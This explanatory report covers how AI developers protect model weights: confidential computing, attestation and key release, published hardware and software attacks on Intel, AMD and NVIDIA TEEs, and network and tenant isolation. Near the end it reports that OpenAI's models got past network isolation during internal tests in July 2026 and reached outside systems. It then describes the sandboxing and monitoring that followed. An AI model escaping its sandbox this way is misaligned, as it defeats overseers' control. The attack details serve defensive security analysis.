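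If an accelerator lacks a trusted execution environment (TEE), engineers can build a bridge to it from a processor that has one. One method uses hardware that lets only the processor's TEE reach the accelerator. Another treats the entire virtual machine as the TEE and attaches the accelerator to it, which is simpler but gives an attacker a whole operating system to search for flaws. Either way, the model weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is "not airtight". The developer would also need other ways to isolate the accelerator's memory and turn off its debugging tools.

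As with NVIDIA's GPUs, a key server releases the key to the weights only after attestation. The program in the TEE includes a temporary public key in its signed report, and the server encrypts the weights' key with it. The host computer relays the messages but can't decrypt the weights' key, because the matching private key never leaves the TEE.

Whoever controls the key server can decrypt the weights, so its location matters. The easiest choice is the cloud provider's own key service, which may already be able to check the provider's TEEs. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account could simply edit the access policy and decrypt the weights. The provider could also bypass the policy, so this option doesn't protect the weights from a provider the developer doesn't trust.

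A developer can avoid this by running the key server on its own machine. The developer then has to secure a connection over an outside network and write software that validates attestation reports. A mistake in that software could let a malicious program pass the check and receive the key.

The most secure arrangement puts the key server inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the top two of RAND's five security levels for model weights effectively require this arrangement. Those two levels are meant to withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nations. The arrangement is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key, so engineers may have to keep a TEE running all the time and hold the key in its encrypted memory.

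For especially dangerous models, the white paper suggests keeping the key server offline except when the service needs to decrypt the weights. In 2024, OpenAI contrasted model weights, which have to be online all day, with cryptocurrency cold wallets. The key to the stored copy of the weights can be kept offline most of the time, much like a cold wallet.

If the provider builds the software that runs inside the TEE, the developer can't be sure that it doesn't leak the weights, and if the developer builds it, users can't be sure that it doesn't leak their data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source code and checks that the results are identical. The developer must also withdraw the key server's approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker could run an old version with a known flaw, pass attestation and use the flaw to reach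 the weights.

The design covers only weights in use by a running service, so an insecure backup would make it pointless. If the developer trained the model outside a TEE, readable copies of the weights will already exist. For models that need the top two levels, the white paper advises destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready. It also considers training such models inside a TEE so that even the developer never has direct access to the weights. That would be a big change for researchers, who often need to examine and modify a model's weights. The white paper also leaves out the links between accelerators, which a large model needs to run.

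### Private clouds and confidential GPUs for rent

Apple, Google and Meta had put private clouds into production before OpenAI began its test, as *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Google's Private AI Compute run on the companies' own chips. Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, uses confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs. All three aim to stop the operator from reading users' requests. None gives the complete assurance of end-to-end encryption between two people's phones, because users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the systems that monitor for abuse, among others. Apple and Google design the hardware that is meant to keep them from reading requests. Meta's users have to trust outside chip makers as well as Meta, but Meta would find it harder than Apple or Google to fake the hardware's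 reports if it were dishonest.

Cohere, which develops its own language models for businesses, sells a similar service called Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* lists four parties that could normally read a request: the infrastructure provider, the software platform, the model's supplier and Cohere itself. The service is meant to prevent all four from doing so. It uses confidential virtual machines and confidential GPUs. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* names Intel's attestation service as the verifier, which is better for customers than having Cohere check itself. The model's weights pass through the same protected GPUs, but Cohere's stated goal covers only prompts and responses.

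Ordinary confidential virtual machines are easy to rent. Pattern Labs and Anthropic name Amazon, Google and Microsoft's Azure as providers of confidential computing. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, adds the Chinese company Tencent. These services don't necessarily include a protected GPU. Azure and Google Cloud rent out H100s with confidential computing, but that doesn't show how many such GPUs they run. OpenAI's need to add capacity before a wider release suggests that supply is still limited.

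Smaller companies disclose a little more. Tinfoil advertises confidential computing across several GPUs, with attestation checks that run on the customer's side. Phala's *Inférence privée* shows 41.6 billion tokens a day passing through its service on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, on 25 October 2026. At that volume, confidential GPUs are clearly being used for more than demonstrations. But these companies serve open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their traffic is evidence that customers will use TEEs to protect prompts, but not of how well the hardware protects secret weights.

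Suppliers also offer components for protecting weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes how a developer can send an encrypted model to another company's machines, together with a hardened virtual machine to run it in. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) promotes the company's OpenShift software for the same purpose. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published a Weight Custody Manifest. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and did not test the scheme on real chips.

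### Whether frontier developers protect their own weights this way

The theft of a model could do more harm now than in 2024. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, classified the company's Astra model as "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

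The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI or Anthropic keeps the weights of its main models inside TEEs. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists encryption at rest and in transit, which protects weights in storage and on networks but not while they are in use. The list is not exhaustive, so the omission is only weak evidence that OpenAI doesn't protect weights in use. OpenAI also gave the company Mithril Security a grant for work on confidential computing, but the grant doesn't show that OpenAI uses the results.

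Anthropic has published more, including a February 2026 Risk Report that describes ten "notable" controls on weights. These include limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems and a rule that a second employee must approve access, but not confidential computing. Anthropic wrote that the programme was designed to stop most attackers who don't work for a government, but not nation-states or insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND strongly recommended confidential computing for models that need protection from state-backed attackers, so its absence from the list fits the programme's limited aim. However, Anthropic redacted parts of the report and may be using the technology without saying so.

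Other documents suggest that any use was partial. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) contains a February list of ambitious security projects that the company might begin. One was a study of whether "full adoption of confidential compute" was feasible throughout the research and development of a model, so Anthropic had presumably not done this already. By April the company had started two other projects: a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, and a way to verify that answers come from a particular set of weights.

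By October the verification project had produced a prototype that ran on Anthropic's live service. The company was also signing all its internal token traffic, the text going in and out of its models. This could expose an intruder who secretly replaced or altered a model, but it wouldn't stop an intruder from copying the weights.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) includes new goals, set in October, for the physical security of data centres and the security of the machines themselves, because the company is building its own data centres and running more of its software directly on servers. A developer that owns its data centres no longer has to guard against a landlord, but a TEE could still help protect it against technicians, suppliers and intruders.

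### Power over who may compute

The hardware now on sale partly supports the 2024 critics' fear that authorised chips would let a few companies decide who can use AI. NVIDIA controls both the certificates for its chips and the list of revoked ones. If most important models required a valid certificate, NVIDIA could shut a customer out of all of them by revoking the certificates for that customer's chips, and a government could order it to do so. Smaller chip makers would also be at a disadvantage, because their accelerators, however fast, couldn't run these models without a TEE that the developers accepted.

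Governments might also want to use attestation. MIRI examines TEEs as a way to monitor AI computing while keeping the underlying data private. The alternative it discusses, a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an answer, would slow the model down by several orders of magnitude. Supporters of regulation would see TEEs as a practical way to enforce rules without spying on companies, while the critics would see them as the control over computing they had warned about.

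The reply is that the restriction applies to the weights, not the chip. A developer that refuses to release a key is withholding weights that it already keeps secret. The owner of an NVIDIA GPU can turn confidential computing off, as Asad and Grunseid did for half of their speed tests, and can run any open model with or without it. Attestation can also give power to users, such as Tinfoil's customers, who use it to check on the company that handles their prompts.

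The dependence on NVIDIA is a more serious problem, which encryption doesn't solve. Developers could reduce it by accepting chips from several makers and by running their own verifiers, which would let them decide whether to honour a revocation. Compulsory attestation for every large data centre would need a separate law, but it would be much cheaper to enforce once the chips had the necessary features.

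## Resilience and research: attempts to break the protections

Attestation is useful only if attackers can't fake it. OpenAI's sixth measure called for research into such weaknesses, including ways around its own proposals. OpenAI also wanted designers to assume that any control might fail and to combine several, which security engineers call defence in depth.

Most of the published research concerns trusted computing. Researchers have broken the CPU's part of the protection several times since 2024, on both Intel and AMD chips. The GPU's part has a better record, but outsiders have been able to examine much less of it.

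### Inside NVIDIA's closed system

Gu and colleagues faced three obstacles in analysing the H100. First, NVIDIA's public papers show the chip's security components as boxes in a diagram, with little explanation of what each does, and its patents use broad legal language that could cover many designs. Second, most of the software is closed-source. Third, NVIDIA added the new protections to older software piece by piece, so data travel between the processor and the GPU by several routes, each with its own format and safeguards.

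They worked out which components start the GPU, manage it, sign its attestation reports and encrypt its data. Some of this remains a best guess. For instance, NVIDIA named one component as handling attestation in a talk and a different one in its patents.

In one experiment, Gu and colleagues tested the firewall between the host computer and the GPU's control registers, the settings through which software configures the chip. They tried to read all of the roughly 4.2 million locations where a register could be. About 333,000 returned a value in normal mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 are for, and the researchers asked the company to explain why they need to stay visible.

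They also identified six routes for data and looked at what a hostile host could learn or change on each.

| Route | What a hostile host could see or change |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's management processor | It can't read the commands, but it can read their labels and might reorder, repeat or drop commands. |
| Memory transfers through that processor | The time a transfer takes gives a hint of its size. |
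| Reports of memory errors | It can see when a new error occurs, which is rare. |
| Management of memory shared by processor and GPU | It can read and alter some queue data, but the GPU checks signatures on the commands themselves. |
| Wiping of GPU memory | It can read the wiping commands and tamper with the signal that wiping has finished. |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because NVIDIA's software for this route is closed. |

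None of the leaks the researchers found exposes weights or prompts. But they couldn't inspect the CUDA route, which carries model weights. They saw NVIDIA's software fetch encryption keys for that route and inferred that the software must encrypt the weights, though they couldn't confirm how well.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team and recommended that it encrypt the exposed labels and disguise the timing. Their paper records no reply or fix. They mention that newer drivers have separate keys for memory wiping, one of which is not yet in use, but they don't connect this change with their report to NVIDIA.

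They tested one H100 at a time, so their results don't cover the encrypted links between GPUs that came with Blackwell.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

The processor's part of the protection depends on encrypting the confidential virtual machine's memory. Intel's older technology for personal computers, SGX, could encrypt up to 512 megabytes. To encrypt as much as a terabyte on servers, Intel gave up some of SGX's guarantees. The same data in the same place in memory now always produce the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processor also can't detect whether the data it reads back are out of date.

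Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe their attack on the first of these weaknesses, which they made public in October 2025. The attack uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module and lets the attacker watch the traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. It worked on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

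Chuang and colleagues used the encrypted traffic to recover the key with which the Intel processor in a fully updated machine authenticates its attestation reports. The key let them sign reports describing any machine in any state they chose. A forum overview, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* (2026), mentions a forged report with nonsensical measurements that still passed verification at Intel's highest level of trust. The interposer also captured encrypted memory on AMD's newest server processors, even though these can hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the host's software. The researchers used it to extract signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

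Researchers defeated a GPU's attestation without breaking the GPU itself. They presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, alongside a forged Intel report. Two applications built on software from Phala, the confidential computing company, accepted the reports even though the work was running without a trusted execution environment.

The two applications were a programming notebook and a chat interface, but the same trick could also threaten the weights of a developer's secret model. A thief who could fake both reports might get the key server to send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, then use it to decrypt any copy of the encrypted file. The key is so small that limits on how fast data can leave a network would not stop its theft, so those limits would have to cover the encrypted file too. A provider may be tempted to guard that file less carefully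 because it is encrypted.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) exploited the other weakness with parts costing $159. Its interposer blocks selected updates to memory, so the processor carries on with old data, which decrypt correctly, and nothing looks wrong. TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which an operator might notice, whereas DDRop's runs at full speed. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs a few minutes with the hardware and can do everything else remotely. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel TDX system, and that earlier attacks had only read data.

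Under TDX's default setting, De Meulemeester and colleagues could read the memory of someone else's confidential virtual machine while leaving its attestation intact. A stricter optional setting blocks this, but it doesn't stop an attacker from starting a virtual machine with a back door and obtaining a valid attestation report that falsely identifies it as the approved one. For a developer who releases keys after attestation, this second attack is at least as dangerous, because the attacker never has to touch a machine running the model.

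### The chip makers' reply

Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that both companies had already responded the same way to Battering RAM, a $50 interposer for older DDR4 memory. According to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*, NVIDIA also acknowledged the TEE.fail findings and was preparing a public statement.

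The chip makers have a reasonable case. They had published the exclusion before the attacks, and they expect the data centre's operator to control who touches the machines. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't repair existing chips by changing their microcode, the low-level code that a manufacturer can update. A customer who trusts the provider's physical security but worries about hackers in its software may still get the protection Intel and AMD promised.

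OpenAI wanted more than that, writing that weights "must not be accessible by unauthorized cloud engineers or datacenter technicians". Technicians open servers and replace memory modules as part of their job. De Meulemeester and colleagues list them among those who could install an interposer, along with anyone who can tamper with parts on their way to the data centre, and governments that compel the owner to grant access. OpenAI was worried about attackers with strategic aims, so it can hardly exclude government access from its threat model.

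By the chip makers' own account, their TEEs can't keep out a dishonest technician without physical safeguards. OpenAI asked for those safeguards separately, and the attacks don't defeat its proposals as a whole. But the attacks do undermine the idea that a developer would no longer need to trust the company hosting its hardware, since that company usually hires both the technicians and the guards.

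NVIDIA's threat model includes basic physical attacks on the connection between processor and GPU, but someone who can reach that connection can probably also reach the memory modules in the same server. Intel's and AMD's exclusions apply to attacks on that memory, so their narrower threat models limit the protection of the whole system.

Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust*, an article about hardware flaws from 2023 to 2025, nevertheless claims that, side channels aside, outsiders had found no break of core guarantees, including confidential computing isolation, on Intel's latest platforms. That claim is defensible only if physical attacks are also excluded, because Intel's own announcement about TEE.fail, a physical attack, lists the recent Xeon 6 processors among those affected.

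Chuang and colleagues suggest two partial remedies. A service can check that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or it can release secrets only to processors on a list of those it knows are in safe places. Several blockchain services were introducing both. Such a list would block a forged report signed with a key from a server in someone's home, but it would do little against a technician who attacks a listed processor.

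A real fix needs new memory encryption, and there is no sign that one is close. Amir (2026) reported in November, in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, that AMD was building protection against physical attack into its chips. The protection appears to be for Versal, a family of reprogrammable chips, rather than the processors in AI servers. Tamper resistance inside a chip would also leave the connection to separate memory modules exposed.

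### Attacks that need no physical access

Intel and AMD do promise to protect confidential virtual machines from a hostile host's software, but researchers have broken that protection too. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP. The host interferes with the processor's start-up so that critical memory protections never take effect. It can then read and change the memory of confidential virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports. The same research project had already broken SEV-SNP by corrupting how the processor routes its internal traffic.

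*SKYFALL* describes a different attack on AMD processors, which lets software with high privileges recover data that a confidential virtual machine has left in the processor's cache. The attack builds on an earlier family of attacks and exploits gaps in AMD's fixes for them. AMD gave the flaw an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, whereas Intel never did so for TEE.fail.

Software flaws are more dangerous than interposers in that an intruder can exploit them from another country and on many servers at once, but they are easier to fix. Gu and colleagues note that such flaws in processor TEEs need timely firmware and microcode updates. These updates help only if the developer's key server refuses machines that lack them.

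Some software-only attacks leak information that vendors don't promise to protect. TDXRay traces which parts of memory a confidential virtual machine uses on Intel's TDX. This doesn't directly reveal the data in memory, but it can reveal what a program is doing. When asked whether its own processors were at risk, AMD replied in a bulletin, *TDXRay*, that the techniques were already known and out of scope.

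Another weakness affects the connection between a user and a TEE. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that websites use. An attacker can let the user check a genuine server and then divert the data to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and a product from Edgeless Systems. A working group of the IETF, the internet standards body, has been adding formal verification (mathematical proofs about a protocol's behaviour) to its new standards in this area.

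### Designs that outsiders can check

Two projects from June 2026 try to reduce how much customers have to trust without being able to check. *OpenPcc* (2026) compares existing designs for private AI services and finds that none lets an outsider rebuild a complete, ready-to-use service from source code and confirm that the result matches what the servers are running. Apple publishes the software its servers run, but not enough of the source code to reproduce it. Google and Anthropic publish neither the software nor enough source code to reproduce it.

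The comparison also marks Apple down because the company vouches for its own hardware. The text criticizes Google for the same thing, but the table of grades gives Google full marks on this point. Google's service uses AMD processors alongside its own accelerators, which may explain the higher grade.

OpenPcc's prototype is open source and runs on hardware anyone can buy, an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100. It combines the attestation of both chips in one signed token, which also contains the server's public key. The service's operator can't vouch for the hardware alone, because the attestation comes from Intel and NVIDIA. In a test with Llama-3 8B, a small open model, OpenPcc added less than 10% to the GPU's calculation time for each request, not counting the overhead of the TEEs. Tying the token to the server's key should make diversion harder, but Sardar's results are a good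 reason to test it.

The other project guards against administrators. Many companies manage their servers with a program called Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a session with full rights inside a confidential virtual machine. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENCLAVEX* that the virtual machine's encryption doesn't protect against these administrators. Their system, EnclaveX, attests the particular application as well as the virtual machine and the GPU, and gives decryption keys only to that application. It also turns off the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

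This addresses a danger OpenAI described in 2024, an attacker with a stolen login, more directly than NVIDIA's design does. It added no measurable slowdown beyond that of the confidential hardware. Outsiders couldn't check all of it, because the component that measures applications had yet to be made open source.

Schambach and colleagues promise too much protection against physical attacks. Their threat model includes an attacker who probes memory, but their prototype relies on Intel's TDX, and Intel doesn't promise that TDX will stop such an attacker. OpenPcc also relies on TDX. Open code helps outsiders find mistakes in software, but an attestation report signed with a stolen Intel key could still deceive a careful user of either system.

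### How much extra layers help

Suppose three protections each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Defence in depth is attractive because it can combine mediocre protections into a good one.

The result changes greatly if the protections depend on the same thing. Let *c* be the chance that a shared dependency fails and disables all three protections, and *r* the chance that each protection fails independently when the dependency works. The chance of losing all three is then *c* + (1 − *c*) × *r*³. In the table, each protection still fails one time in ten overall, and only the proportion of failures with a shared cause varies.

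| Failures with a shared cause | Chance that all three protections fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| One in ten | About 1 in 93 |
| Half | About 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

If even one failure in ten has a shared cause, the combined protections are nearly eleven times as likely to fail as they would be if their failures were independent. Adding a fourth protection doesn't help much when many failures share a cause. With independent failures, it would reduce the odds of all the protections failing from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand, but if half the failures have the same cause, the odds stay at about one in twenty.

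The figures are only illustrations. Real attackers make matters worse because they don't strike at random and have every reason to look for the shared dependency first.

The processor's TEE is the most obvious target in systems that protect weights, because the GPU's protection relies on it. If an attacker can forge the processor's attestation report, the key server may hand over the key to the encrypted weights, which would let the attacker ignore the confidential virtual machine and the GPU's firewall.

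Buying from two chip makers gives only limited independence. Intel and AMD both left out the check that data in memory is current, and the DDRop attack works against both. NVIDIA is also a shared dependency, since it vouches for both the GPU and its firmware.

Several protections can also depend on the same people. One administrator account might control the key server's list of approved machines, the network's rules about what data may leave, and the alarms. A single data centre company might employ the technicians, choose the guards and run the network. A developer could reduce the overlap by keeping the list of approved chips itself, dividing control of keys and networks between different staff, and paying someone other than the data centre company to inspect servers for added hardware.

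OpenAI also wanted security teams to practise interrupting attacks, which requires alarms that don't depend on the protection that has just failed. After a successful DDRop attack, the victim's attestation remains valid, so a team that watched only attestation reports would see nothing unusual. It would need other evidence, such as a record of who had opened the server.

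## Network and tenant isolation

A remote thief who has broken into a server still has to get the weights out of the data centre over a network. OpenAI's second measure dealt with those networks, and with keeping the weights away from the cloud provider's other customers and its own staff.

### Why OpenAI avoided the word "airgap"

Strictly speaking, an airgapped computer has no connection to outside networks. OpenAI agreed that separating networks is a powerful protection, and gave the control systems of critical infrastructure as an example. But it called "airgap" an "underspecified term" that plays down the compromises of isolating a service people use over the internet.

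A promise to airgap a commercial model means little unless the developer lists the connections that remain. The model has to receive prompts and send back answers, its servers need software updates, and engineers have to restart failed machines and collect error logs. No online AI service is airgapped if any one of these connections disqualifies it, but if all of them are allowed, almost any data centre could claim to be airgapped.

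OpenAI asked instead for "flexible network isolation" that would let AI systems work while cut off from the internet and other untrusted networks. This would remove routes for attackers to get in and take data out. OpenAI wanted management networks, which administrators use to control the machines, to meet the same standard. An intruder on a management network may be able to copy disks or switch off the isolation itself. OpenAI accepted that administrators need access, so it concentrated on reducing what an attacker could do with it. It also acknowledged that such isolation would not suit internet-facing tools and might be appropriate only for the most sensitive work.

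OpenAI wanted tenant isolation designed to eliminate whole classes of flaws that could let someone with access to one tenant reach weights in another. Fixing these flaws one at a time would not be enough, because an attacker needs to find only one that defenders have missed.

### OpenAI's research environment in June 2024

On 5 June 2024, a month after the proposals, OpenAI described the defences of its research supercomputers in *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI*. The supercomputers ran on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and used Kubernetes to manage their workloads. Researchers connected through a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between a user and a private network. Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, checked who they were and looked for unusual logins.

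The network blocked outgoing connections by default, so programs could reach only the internet destinations on an allowlist. OpenAI kept the list short by using private links, which connect one cloud service to another without crossing the public internet. It also used private links to reach the storage that held its research models' weights.

A researcher who needed those weights had to request access through AccessManager, an internal tool that used a language model to suggest suitably narrow permissions. More than one person had to approve the request, and the permission expired after a set time unless renewed. An attacker with a stolen login would therefore have had to find an account with current permission or deceive the approvers. Changes to the software that configured the infrastructure also needed approval from more than one person.

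For some riskier tasks, OpenAI used gVisor, which adds a layer of isolation between a program and the server's operating system. The company also allowed exceptions to its rules, with other controls to compensate, because researchers' needs change quickly. It didn't say how many exceptions there were or how long the allowlist was, so it is hard to judge how strict the isolation was in practice.

An allowlist limits where data can go, but not how fast it can be sent. An attacker sending data through an approved destination at 10 megabytes per second could steal a terabyte of weights in about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes per second, the theft would take nearly four months, giving the security team far more time to notice. OpenAI didn't mention a limit on transfer speed, but it may have had one, since it withheld details of how it detected intruders. Anthropic later listed such a limit among its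 own controls.

The research environment met some of the goals from May and left others to Microsoft.

| Goal in May 2024 | What OpenAI described in June 2024 |
|---|---|
| Sensitive systems can work offline | Partly met. The network blocked most outgoing connections, but the environment still had approved routes to the internet. |
| Management networks follow the same rule | Partly met. Staff used a VPN, and changes needed several approvals, but OpenAI described no isolated management network. |
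| Other tenants can't reach the weights | Left to Microsoft. |
| The provider's engineers can't reach the weights | Left to Microsoft. |

"Left to Microsoft" means that OpenAI described no protection of its own, though Microsoft may have had some. Confidential computing, one of the May proposals, could have helped with the last goal, but OpenAI described those proposals as future controls.

OpenAI said that a leading security consultancy had carried out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, and that its own staff ran similar exercises, but it published no results. According to Dataconomy, the Financial Times later reported that OpenAI kept proprietary technology on offline systems. That goes further than the June 2024 description, but it doesn't show which models' weights, if any, were on those systems.

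### A flaw in Microsoft's identity service

In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a way into almost any company's account on Entra ID, the service that OpenAI's research environment used to identify its staff. He describes it in *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025).

Microsoft's services used internal passes, called Actor tokens, to act on behalf of a user. Mollema obtained one for his own test tenant and altered a request so that it named a different tenant. An old Microsoft interface accepted the request because it didn't properly check which tenant the token came from. He could then act as any user in the other tenant, including a Global Admin, the most powerful kind of administrator. He tried this only on tenants he had permission to use.

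Mollema believes the flaw exposed every Entra ID tenant, except probably those in the separate clouds Microsoft runs for some governments. *CVE-2025-55241*, MITRE's entry for the flaw in the public register of vulnerabilities, rates its severity at 10 out of 10.

A Global Admin can take control of everything a company keeps in Azure, so an attacker who gained that role at OpenAI could in principle have bypassed the approvals in AccessManager and given a new account access to the storage holding the weights. The private link might have slowed the attacker down, but a Global Admin could probably have changed the network settings as well. Customers couldn't have prevented this by tightening their own security, because Actor tokens ignored the access policies that customers set.

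Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide three days later. In August it also stopped customers' credentials from obtaining Actor tokens for the old interface. A Microsoft vice president told The Stack that the company had found no evidence of abuse. That is hard for anyone else to check, because an attacker could have read a tenant's data without leaving a record in the victim's logs. Changes would usually have been logged, but they would have looked like a real administrator's work to a defender who didn't know the signs.

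The fix closed one vulnerability, whereas OpenAI had asked for designs that rule out this type of vulnerability. Microsoft was already working on that. According to The Stack, Microsoft said a week before Mollema's report that it had dealt with more than 1,000 cases in which its applications held excessive privileges. Mollema pointed out that Microsoft had not disclosed how many services still used Actor tokens.

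### Sharing a machine with strangers

The Entra ID flaw was in a service that all of Microsoft's cloud customers shared. Customers can also share a physical server, and a flaw that the security company Wiz found the same month shows how that can go wrong.

Cloud companies often run customers' software in containers, packages that keep programs apart but share one operating system. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets these programs use a GPU. Wiz found that a malicious container could break out through the toolkit and gain full control of the server. The flaw, rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity, came from a subtle configuration mistake, and an attacker could exploit it with a three-line file.

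TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* (2025) explains that on a server shared by several customers, one malicious container could have compromised the other customers' data and models. SC Media reports that Wiz examined more than 100,000 public cloud environments and estimated that about 37% could be vulnerable. NVIDIA patched the flaw, but every operator then had to install the update. Wiz presented its discovery as research and did not link it to a known theft.

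A couple of months earlier, according to The Hacker News (2025), Wiz had described a way around the fix for another serious flaw in the same toolkit. Wiz concluded that containers are not a strong security barrier and that nobody should rely on them alone. OpenAI's use of gVisor for riskier tasks was consistent with that advice.

A large AI developer can avoid much of this danger by renting whole servers, which it then shares with no other customer. OpenAI's research supercomputers presumably worked this way. But renting whole servers would not have protected a developer from the Entra ID flaw, because the developer would still have shared Microsoft's identity service with millions of other users.

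### Moving isolation onto separate chips

An attacker who escapes from a container and takes over a server can also change any network rules that the server enforces. NVIDIA's approach is to enforce the rules on its BlueField chips, which it calls data processing units (DPUs). These chips handle a server's network traffic separately from the main processor.

The latest version, BlueField-4, is part of the Vera Rubin system. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it handles up to 800 gigabits per second and has built-in tenant isolation. NVIDIA's DOCA software can keep tenants' networks apart, enforce access rules, look for threats and encrypt traffic at the same speed, without using the server's main processor. At that speed, a terabyte of weights would pass through in ten seconds, so rules that could only be enforced on slower traffic would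 be of little use inside an AI cluster.

These figures and descriptions come from NVIDIA, not from an independent attempt to break the isolation. The protection also depends on who controls the chips. If the infrastructure provider sets the rules on the DPU, the DPU protects tenants from one another but not from the provider. NVIDIA promises customers "more control", but it relies mainly on confidential computing to protect them from the provider. Tech Edition says eleven cloud companies, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave, are adopting confidential computing. A DPU would also not protect against a flaw in the service that decides who counts as an administrator.

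### What changes with more providers

The research environment OpenAI described in June 2024 ran on one company's cloud. OpenAI has since spread its work across more infrastructure providers. In a 2026 post on its supercomputer networks, it says it built its first three generations of supercomputers over several years in close collaboration with partners. It decided that Stargate, its programme of much larger data centres, would require far simpler designs in every layer, including the network.

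Each new provider has its own identity service, management network and engineers. OpenAI has to check all of them, and a thief can choose the weakest. Giving copies of the weights to more providers therefore increases the risk of theft, unlike adding layers of protection around one copy. If each provider had a 2% chance in a given year of a failure that exposed the weights it holds, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing the weights somewhere that year would be 2% with one provider, nearly 10% with five and about 18% with ten.

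Using more providers does have one security advantage, because a flaw at one company needn't affect all of OpenAI's systems. This helps keep ChatGPT running after an attack, but it doesn't help keep the model weights secret, since a thief needs only one copy.

A developer can limit the number of copies of its most valuable models by refusing to put them in some places. OpenAI has reserved the right to do this in its OpenAI for Countries partnerships. The programme's security paper says some advanced models may carry risks incompatible with certain sites. OpenAI also promises to approve every grant of access itself. This promise is easier to keep if the hardware enforces it, particularly in a data centre where a foreign government has influence over the owner.

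### A threat already inside the network

In July 2026 OpenAI's own models got past network isolation during internal tests and reached outside systems.

OpenAI's May 2024 proposals covered sophisticated outside attackers and insiders at data centres, and the June description added unauthorised staff and stolen employee accounts. Neither treated a model in training as a possible attacker.

Some of the 2024 controls work as well against a model as against a person. A network that blocks all but approved destinations does so regardless of who is trying to connect. Login checks are much less useful, because the model is already running inside the network. Researchers may also have given it tools to execute code and browse the web, because they want it to learn to use them. A model can also do damage outside the network without taking any weights with it, so a security team that looks only for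 large data transfers could miss the attack.

In its research clusters, OpenAI first paused work in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. On 18 August it set out stronger requirements in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

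Under the workload isolation requirements, code written by a model must now run in a stronger sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can reach. The rule also covers ordinary software that a model's output could compromise. This means OpenAI now treats what its models write as untrusted, much as a web company treats files uploaded by strangers.

Network isolation has to hold after a single failure, so a model that takes over one task or supporting service should not be able to reach the internet or OpenAI's other internal networks through that alone. OpenAI also removed shared services that might have been vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that accounts hold all the time. It began investing in automated tests in which its own models repeatedly attack the isolation boundaries.

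The strictest requirements apply to Astra, the model that OpenAI later classified as "Critical" for cybersecurity, and to all work related to cyberattacks. In August, many of Astra's training and evaluation tasks had yet to move to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first.

The company also expanded its monitoring, which has to catch any threats that isolation doesn't stop. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In an hour, an attacker sending data at 10 megabytes per second could remove 36 gigabytes, under 4% of a one-terabyte model. At the full speed of a modern data centre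 link, the attacker could take the whole model long before anyone saw the alert. Monitoring therefore protects weights much better if the network also limits how fast data can leave.

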